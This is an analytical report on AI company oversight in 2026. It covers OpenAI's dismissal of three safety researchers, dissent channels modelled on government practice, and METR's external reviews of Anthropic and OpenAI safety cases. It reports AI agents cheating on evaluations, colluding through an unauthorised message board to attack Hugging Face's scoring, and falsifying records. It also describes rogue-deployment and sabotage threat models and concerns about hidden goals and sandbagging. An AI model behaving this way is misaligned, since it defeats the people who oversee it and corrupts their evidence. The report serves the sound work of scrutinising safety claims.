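On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to disappear. A week later, the company dismissed all three researchers.

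The three researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for being fired. Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He said it gave him no details and nothing in writing. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked its intellectual property (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Wang said OpenAI accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email.

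In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking the story. They write that Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting work and had asked OpenAI to remove that access. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. Korbak and Balesni believed they had stayed within the rules, which OpenAI was still writing during the Hugging Face investigation.

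OpenAI rejects this account. Its October 9 statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the company found a serious breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It also says that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that Wang's access to the email account was not itself the problem.

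### Retaliation or a breach of the rules?

There are good reasons to take OpenAI's account seriously. Somebody had leaked information about its model designs, which are among its most valuable secrets. Disappearing messages prevent an employer from checking what its staff have shared, although Korbak calls them a basic security precaution in Silicon Valley. Anthropic also forbids its staff to share model architectures with METR, even though it has agreed to give METR's evaluators access close to an employee's. 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of slowing AI development, so the company evidently does not fire everyone who disagrees with it.

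The researchers' suspicions are also reasonable. OpenAI dismissed three prominent critics at once, apparently for different conduct, and the three say the company never explained in writing what information they were accused of mishandling. Employers often keep such details private to protect themselves and their former staff, but outsiders then have only a vague accusation to weigh against the researchers' detailed denial.

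The dismissals may also have been for real violations that OpenAI would have overlooked in less troublesome employees. To test this, someone independent would have to read the evidence and compare the dismissals with how the company treated other people who used Signal or opened the wrong email. The board's Safety and Security Committee, one of the addressees of the researchers' letter, could commission such a review and publish its conclusion without revealing the secrets.

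A claim under Senate Bill 53 would probably depend on what the researchers had said inside the company, because the act covers internal warnings about a catastrophic danger but not conversations with METR or Redwood. However, a court might decide that a warning about less readable reasoning in future models was not specific enough.

Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He is not a neutral witness, but unclear rules could have this effect even if all three dismissals were justified, because employees who don't know what is allowed will probably avoid anything that might be forbidden.

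The effect of fear on reporting depends on how many people know about a problem. Suppose ten employees notice a fault and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 89%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 40%. If only three people know, the same fear cuts it from 49% to 14%. Fear therefore reduces the chance of a report by the largest proportion in the most secret projects, where outsiders are also least likely to notice a problem.

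OpenAI told its staff that it "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations to admit outside assessors, keep models' reasoning readable and support open discussion. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it. Its actions are better evidence. In November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, so the dismissals did not end that work, as the researchers had feared they would. But OpenAI had already been negotiating such contracts, so the letter may not have been why it signed.

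The researchers also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety groups. Such rules would take little effort to write, and staff would no longer have to guess what they are allowed to say. Assessors may still find it hard to use what employees tell them. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, one of the four, cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

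### Signing a letter or resigning

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development. The number of signatories later rose to nearly 1,400, which Wang guessed was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers. Signing with hundreds of colleagues is safer than objecting alone, since no company could easily fire them all. The letter was probably also easier to sign because it called for government action and did not accuse a particular employer of releasing an unsafe model.

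Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who had worked at OpenAI, resigned a few days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack in late August. He accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". His warning on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade" spread widely (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

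On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and President Trump called the warnings a "hoax".

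Mowshowitz calls Coxon the tipping point for the slowdown, but Coxon's resignation may have mattered mainly because it came when many people in the industry already agreed with him and were waiting for somebody else to say so. The July letter had already made the same case, and METR had just shown how badly OpenAI had lost control of its agents. Coxon himself said that METR's report had shaken him.

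David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn after three and a half years. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, so he knew well how the company turned test results into public claims. In his resignation essay, quoted at length by Mowshowitz, he argued that new rules would not be enough without a change of culture. He wanted AI companies to be run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection against ordinary human error. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had ever had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

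Joshua Achiam, who still worked at OpenAI, publicly called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". Staff can evidently agree with a departing critic in public, at least about general practices. His agreement doesn't show whether OpenAI will hire the experts Robinson wanted, but outsiders can check that.

A resignation is believable because the critic gives up a job, and often money. But the company also loses somebody who knew where the problems were. Robinson can still explain how OpenAI wrote its past safety reports, but he can't object to the next one before it comes out. Resignations are also much more visible than objections that succeed in private. If an engineer persuades a manager to delay a launch by a week, the public may never hear of it, so the lack of known successes is only weak evidence that internal dissent fails.

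### Nuclear engineers and diplomats

Two US government agencies have run formal dissent systems for decades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, lets employees file a "differing professional opinion" when they disagree with a technical decision. A panel, usually of three people, reviews the opinion, and the employee can suggest candidates for one of the seats. A senior manager then decides and explains the decision in writing. The employee can appeal and, once the case is closed, ask the agency to publish the file.

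This procedure gives dissenting employees a reasoned answer, on the substance, from people who did not make the original decision. The published rules at AI companies mostly lack this. But the NRC's roughly 3,000 employees typically submit only a handful of these opinions a year.

In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for. He wanted it shut down until its owner could show that it was safe. The NRC rejected his argument in 2014 and again on appeal. Peck could disagree openly, and the agency answered him in detail, but the plant kept running. He may have been wrong about the danger, so this outcome doesn't show that the system failed.

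Joram Hopenfeld, another NRC engineer, had more success. He spent much of the 1990s arguing that the agency underestimated the danger from cracked steam generator tubes. In 2001, a group from the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety found that some of his concerns had merit, and the agency added them to its research plans. Partial victories like this make it hard to calculate a success rate, since managers can reject an employee's main demand and still accept some of the reasoning. A delay that long would also be a serious problem at an AI company, which might release dozens of models in that time.

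The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could criticise foreign policy without leaking to the press. Messages go to the secretary of state's policy planning staff, who must acknowledge them within two working days and normally reply within 30 to 60. Diplomats used the channel 123 times in its first four decades.

Few of these messages are known to have reversed a policy, but most remain confidential, so there is no reliable success rate for them either. In one of the earliest, sent in April 1971, Archer Blood and his colleagues at the US consulate in Dhaka condemned their government's silence about the Pakistani army's killings in what is now Bangladesh. The Nixon administration continued to support Pakistan and removed Blood from his post.

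Half a century later, in July 2021, about two dozen staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that Afghan forces could collapse quickly and to urge faster evacuations. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said he read the message and replied, and that some of its suggestions were already under way. Kabul fell a month later. The channel had carried an accurate warning to the right person within days, but there was little time left to act on it. In May 2026, OpenAI did not get its own warning sign to the right person that quickly.

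The department forbids reprisals against people who use the channel, but how far employees trust that rule depends on the leaders who apply it. When about 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban in 2017, the White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or leave.

Surveys suggest that such fears are realistic. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, surveyed them in 1992 and 2010. In both years, about a third of those who believed others had identified them as the source of a report of wrongdoing said they had then experienced reprisals or threats. These figures reflect employees' own perceptions, and accusing a colleague of wrongdoing is more hostile than disagreeing about an earthquake fault. But federal employees have much stronger job protection than most staff at AI companies, who may also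 lose valuable shares if they are dismissed.

### What a company could count

An AI company could check whether its system for handling dissent works by recording how many objections it receives, how long it takes to answer them and how many lead to a change. It could also compare objectors' pay and promotions with those of similar colleagues two years later. Publishing these totals would reveal no trade secrets, although a company with very few cases might have to combine several years to protect people's identities.

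A low number of objections could mean that staff see few problems or that they are afraid to report them. An anonymous survey could help separate the two by asking employees whether they had seen a serious safety problem in the past year, whether they had reported it and, if not, why. If 50 people had seen one and only five had reported it, the board would know not to take the low number of objections as reassurance.

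## What have outside reviewers found when they checked a company's safety claims?

Outside reviewers have generally agreed with developers that the risk from current models is low, but they have often found the developers' reasons weak. Most of the public evidence comes from METR, which examined four of Anthropic's safety arguments between October 2025 and October 2026. It accepted the conclusion every time, but by the last review mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

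The reviews also caught mistakes that Anthropic had missed, including a wrong statement about how it trained its models. But readers have to take a growing share of this work on trust. In November 2026, Anthropic edited a report on its progress to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Right answer, weak argument

In its reviews, METR grades each claim on whether the company gave enough information, whether the reasoning is rigorous, and whether METR agrees with the claim. It can therefore accept a conclusion while faulting the reasoning behind it. METR calls a problem "significant" if it creates real doubt about a claim but doesn't overturn the main conclusion, and "critical" if it would make METR reject that conclusion.

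A weak safety argument matters even when its conclusion is true, because the company will probably use the same reasoning for its next model. If that reasoning would have reached the same conclusion about a dangerous model, it won't help detect one.

| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | Does METR agree? | Does the argument support it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Risk of sabotage is very low | Yes | Mostly, with three significant problems |
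| March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Risk of sabotage is very low but not negligible | Yes | In part, since several supporting claims are weak |
| May 2026, automated research | Risk of catastrophe is very low | Yes, because of outside evidence | No |
| October 2026, misalignment in high-stakes settings | Risk is low | Yes, as a best guess | Not well enough to rule out misalignment with confidence |

### A checklist for the company

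METR's first review was of the pilot sabotage report. METR started work in August 2025, about two months before publication, and read the unredacted text and samples from Anthropic's behavioural tests. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of things that had to be true for METR's reasoning to hold, including that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform in tests and that there was no known reason to think the model's written reasoning looked misleadingly innocent.

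A checklist like this makes it harder to mislead a reviewer by leaving something out, because the company has to confirm or deny each point. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also arranged private interviews with staff who had not seen the answers, but had held only one by the time of publication. That interview turned up no substantial inconsistencies.

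The review's most useful discovery came from the checklist. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The internal misunderstanding behind the first answer had lasted through months of drafting.

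As Anthropic responded, METR's list of problems shrank from 6 significant and 17 minor ones to 3 significant and 9 minor, although some on the final list were new. The main remaining disagreement was about hidden motives. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to reason at length to hide a bad motive or recognise a test. METR still thought serious sabotage was unlikely, because the model was not very capable.

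The review was better suited to catching honest mistakes than deceit. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power went into each model, and it acknowledged at the time that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

### Two versions of the same argument

Anthropic made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the February 11 version. METR saw a draft of the internal review and the five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public text, and the company answered more than two dozen questions.

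METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its first major objection was that the model might have recognised Anthropic's tests as artificial, which would make good behaviour in them less reassuring. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the tests had not caught. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for its predecessor, though the two sets of measurements were not strictly comparable. Its second objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model could not do. METR said it was uncertain about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

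METR added that its confidence in the conclusion rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A company deciding whether to release a model has no such record. If part of the case for safety depends on that record, the case was weaker when the company decided to release the model than at the time of METR's review.

Anthropic received a draft of the review on February 25 and sent back a revised report on March 3. METR then wrote a second review under the same title, in which it kept its two major objections but dropped two significant problems and six minor ones. One of the dropped problems concerned the origins of misalignment. METR had pointed out that bad goals might arise in earlier stages of training as well as in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards.

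METR (2026) summarizes both reviews and recommends the first, because it covers the report as METR originally received it. This is sensible because most safety arguments get no outside review before publication, so the original report better shows how well a company argues without help.

METR dropped some of its concerns for reasons the public cannot see. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 refused less often than earlier models to help with AI safety research. METR wanted to know why, and withdrew its objection after receiving a private explanation. METR also learned privately that an experiment on covert side tasks had flaws and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments.

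METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor close to 100% of its coding agent's activity instead of 10%. Coverage had risen by August, possibly in part because of METR, although Anthropic had been considering wider monitoring since the pilot report.

### The survey of sixteen employees

In May 2026, METR published its most critical assessment of an Anthropic argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its models had outgrown most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

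Anthropic gave METR the questions and details of how it had followed up the answers. METR found that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen employees who each put the chance at 40% would therefore have given the same unanimous result as sixteen who put it at 0.1%, though only the second group's estimates would support a claim of very low risk.

The survey's wording may also have influenced respondents. Its title and introduction stated that the company would use the answers to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold, and one table included questions about abilities "we don't expect to see".

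Five of the 16 at first gave more worrying answers. Three thought the model was likely to meet the standard, and two thought it already did. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they meant. Even if nobody felt any pressure, a check like this can only make the result more reassuring, because an employee who had underestimated the model was not asked again.

Anthropic reported afterwards that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. In March, METR had written that all five changed their answers, and it learned otherwise only from later correspondence with Anthropic. A reviewer that knows only what the company has published can repeat the company's errors.

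METR identified two gaps in the logic as well. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without arguing that automation would become dangerous in AI research first. It also treated full automation as the danger, although models that only assisted researchers could speed up progress a great deal. Six months later, METR reported that something like this speedup was happening at Anthropic.

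METR (2026) says in the summary of its original review that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests, and because nobody had credibly reported, after months of public use, that the model was automating an important field of research. The updated review assumed that Anthropic would correct the miscounted answer, so METR removed one significant problem and one minor one. The main verdict did not change, because rewording could not fix the survey.

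The agreement was also narrower than it might have seemed. It did not cover the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

### Low risk, for now

The October 2026 review dealt with Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low as of July. Such misalignment was one of three threats in the August risk report. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic had set out its reasoning more formally for this threat than for the other two.

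METR's reviewers, who had read the internal version, thought Anthropic was probably right, but they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and much less on the company's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

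The reviewers also said they were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk, which limits how much their agreement should reassure anyone. Suppose METR would agree with a "low" rating 90% of the time when it was correct and 60% of the time when the real risk was higher. A reader who was initially 50% confident in the rating should be only 60% confident after hearing that METR agreed.

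Limited capability is a good reason to think a model is safe, but it will stop applying if models keep improving. In March, METR said the information Anthropic had cut had little influence on its conclusions. In October, however, examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider who read only the public text would therefore have been too optimistic about one of the main safeguards.

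Anthropic's staff found the fourth hacking incident while gathering material for METR's review, so preparing for an outside review can make a company look in places it had neglected, whatever the reviewer concludes.

### Testing models instead of arguments

Other outside organisations have mostly tested how models behave. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and found so much scheming that it advised against releasing that version. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card and released a later version after more training. METR was allowed to discuss these tests with Apollo for its pilot review.

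The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, including the runs in which agents attacked real targets, were also awkward for the developers. Both organisations' tests can show that a model does something dangerous, but not whether the company would notice, which depends on its internal monitoring and staff.

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025 and had OpenAI complete an early version of an assurance checklist. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. METR also used AI to read GPT-5's reasoning. This revealed many cases of cheating, but it helped persuade METR that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

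### Looking inside four companies at once

A reviewer that starts from a company's argument will tend to examine the risks the company chose to discuss. METR tried making its own assessment instead. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These companies gave METR access to internal models and unpublished information. xAI did not participate.

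The report examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without the company's knowledge or permission. METR considered what the agents were capable of, whether they would attempt it, and whether the company would stop them. To assess whether they would attempt it, METR plotted real incidents by how far an agent had knowingly gone beyond what its user wanted and by how deceptive it had been, as described in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). There were 44 such incidents, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the report.

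METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very robust. This is compatible with Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk was very low, because a small deployment that staff can find and shut down is far from catastrophic. But the finding is much more worrying than the words "very low" suggest on their own. URIBurner adds that METR's assessment left out indirect ways in which AI might undermine human control.

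Because four companies took part, rivals could not easily use the findings against any one of them. The report also covered AI systems unavailable to the public, which system cards often leave out.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's most detailed investigation of a single event followed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

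The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had used an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, and only secondarily to steal the answers. A company that thought the agents only wanted answers might protect the answers and leave the scoring system exposed.

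OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. After the investigators questioned how it had compiled the data, the company invited them back for two more days. When they reported that the data was incomplete, it invited them again and supplied a broader set. The published findings are more reliable as a result, and OpenAI deserves credit for responding to criticism during an embarrassing investigation.

But OpenAI also decided what the investigators could study. They could examine only events from June 26 to July 13, which excluded earlier incidents during training, the warning sign that nobody escalated in late May, and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. They could not assess how OpenAI had investigated the attack or whether its planned fixes would work. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

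More access does not necessarily improve a review if the reviewers lack the time to use it. The investigators had more material than they could read in the time available, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they described as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records that the team examined.

OpenAI could remove any unpublished information from the final text. The private version quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, so the investigators had to paraphrase some of the rest. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but disclosed that some of their drafting decisions were affected by the thought that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

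One critic commented under the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for allowing an independent investigation. The critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and to control what they publish.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants outsiders to trace misbehaviour back to the training that may have caused it, and to judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but suggested that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

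### Is Anthropic speeding up?

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement was due to AI. It saw scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and spending, and internal forecasts, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It also met frequently with two of the company's leading specialists on the subject. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times the earlier rate.

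On Anthropic's own index of test scores, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, again with great uncertainty. On a simple reading, this means that if the pace had doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI.

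In informal polls, employees using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because one person working faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate real progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check.

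Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 times in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of these as Models 2, 3 and 4, which all finished training between July and October. Outsiders who could see only released models would have missed part of the acceleration.

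According to Mowshowitz, the result also surprised the METR team, which had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A finding is somewhat easier to believe when it goes against the reviewers' expectations.

An estimate close to 2 matters because a doubling would cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. In the policy's example, the threshold is an 81-fold yearly gain. If the index translated directly into those terms, 1.9 times the normal rate would be a gain of about 65-fold, with a confidence interval from 27-fold to roughly 470-fold. That interval includes the threshold, so the data can't settle whether Anthropic has crossed it. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, thought Anthropic appeared to have done so.

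The answer also affects future reviews, because a risk report must have an external review if it is significantly redacted and covers a model past this threshold. Any other risk report needs one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. Mowshowitz noted in his commentary on the August report that the Trust had not requested a review of it.

### What readers can no longer check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages on the acceleration. Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow progress. METR says it saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but readers cannot see why it concluded this. According to Infobae, METR admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

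Earlier redactions had been less important. In the pilot report, Anthropic cut technical details about training and marked each cut where it occurred. METR judged the cuts reasonable and persuaded the company to summarise some of the missing material. In the Opus 4.6 report, METR thought that Anthropic could have published some information from one of the five passages with little downside. The section on automated research had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence that a reader would need, such as the survey questions.

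METR states whether a company removed anything important to its conclusions. For the Frontier Risk Report and the Hugging Face investigation, it said that no important information was missing except where noted. For the acceleration report, it could only warn readers that much of the best evidence had been removed. These statements help readers decide how much to trust each report, but they depend on METR's judgment of what is important.

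Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons, and he promised it would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

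This is a strong argument for keeping the methods secret. If one technique accounted for much of the acceleration, publishing it could lead every competitor to adopt it. It is a weaker argument for withholding results that would show how fast the risk is growing without showing how to reproduce the progress. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material was methods and how much was results of this kind.

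The cuts may also have made the situation look less serious than it was. METR compared the public and private versions of the August risk report and said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates.

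Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having even with them. He supported a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. A less drastic option would be to let a second team of experts read it in confidence and say publicly whether they agree with METR. Each additional reader would slightly increase the risk of a leak, but competitors would learn nothing from a one-page statement on whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

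## Can a reviewer be independent of a company that controls its access?

A reviewer can be independent of a company in some ways and still depend on it in others. METR takes no payment from the developers it reviews, and in October 2026 Anthropic gave up any veto over what six METR staff working inside the company could publish. But Anthropic still chooses its reviewers, controls what they see and can delete some of what they write.

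The best direct evidence that such arrangements matter comes from a randomised trial in India. Pollution auditors gave about 80% fewer false passes when factories no longer chose or paid them and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. AI developers have adopted only part of that system.

### Five parts of independence

A reviewer may be strong on one part of independence and weak on another. The table shows how five of these parts apply to Anthropic's policy and to METR.

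| Part | Anthropic's rules for formal external reviews | METR's position |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | Anthropic, after consulting its board and with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic chose METR |
| Who pays | The reviewer may have no financial interest in Anthropic | Donors |
| Who controls access | Anthropic, which must share the whole report apart from cuts made for legal reasons | Each developer decides what METR can see |
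| Who can delete text | The reviewer must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish freely | Depends on the agreement for each project |
| Personal ties | No family, romantic or household ties to anyone at Anthropic, for the reviewers or their superiors | Some past ties and a shared professional circle |

Since April 2026, Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewer. This requirement stops executives from choosing a friendly reviewer on their own, but they still propose the candidates, and the Trust is part of Anthropic's governance.

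Anthropic also promises to look for reviewers who have reasons to be candid. For example, it rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. Read literally, that would allow a firm that earned 80% of its income from AI developers, although Anthropic could still reject the firm for lacking reasons to be candid. The policy does not bar a reviewer from taking a job at Anthropic the following year. Anthropic describes the practice as an experiment because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it.

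### What METR gets from the companies

In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. METR refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction, but accepts free model access and computing credits from developers.

METR could presumably pay for its own computing without the credits, but no donor can buy it access to an unreleased model. Access is therefore the more serious dependence, and a company can benefit from it without threatening anyone. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, says in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

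METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's comments, and their worry about deterring other developers influenced some of their decisions. They stood by their findings, and readers know about the pressure only because the reviewers disclosed it. A less scrupulous reviewer could have softened the text without telling readers.

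Working with several developers gives METR some protection, since it could keep working with the others if one shut it out. But a harsh report might make all of them more cautious about giving it access.

There is no agreed minimum level of access that a reviewer could insist on. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

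### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies bring in outside evaluators to work alongside their staff. He said these evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to remove confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

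The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring embedded evaluators from working at more than one company at a time. Either measure could weaken a review, because staff may speak less frankly in front of a colleague, and an evaluator who sees only one company cannot easily compare it with others.

The fear of leaks is reasonable, though. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems. It believed they had reached nothing sensitive. METR sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality and restricts the most sensitive information even among its own staff (METR, 2026).

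By October 15, Anthropic had agreed to much more open terms with METR, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but can require cuts in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was cut.

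That last right makes it riskier for Anthropic to label an embarrassing result a trade secret. The ban on architecture details could still matter, because a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning people can read. If a new design made monitoring harder, METR might notice the change but be unable to find out why it happened.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four things that Anthropic says evaluators of the most capable models need: expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, and METR is the only organisation at the top level. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but, like METR, can publish without permission. Those at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

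SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Because Anthropic can block publication, SecureBio's work would not meet the standard for a formal external review in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic says it reserves this right with new evaluators while they learn how its models work, and that it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom later.

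A favorable review is weaker evidence when the company could have suppressed an unfavorable one. In this case Anthropic has at least told the public that the review is under way, so people will notice if it never appears.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI's November agreements with four assessors go further, although the one with Apollo Research also limits publication.

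It is too early to say how well Anthropic's October terms will work. METR has since published two more reviews of the August risk report, on October 20 and November 5. But Anthropic had, and used, a much broader right to make cuts to METR's November report on the acceleration of Anthropic's research. That study began in August, so an earlier agreement may explain the difference. If the next report of this kind has equally large gaps, the new terms will have changed little.

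### What the White House accord leaves open

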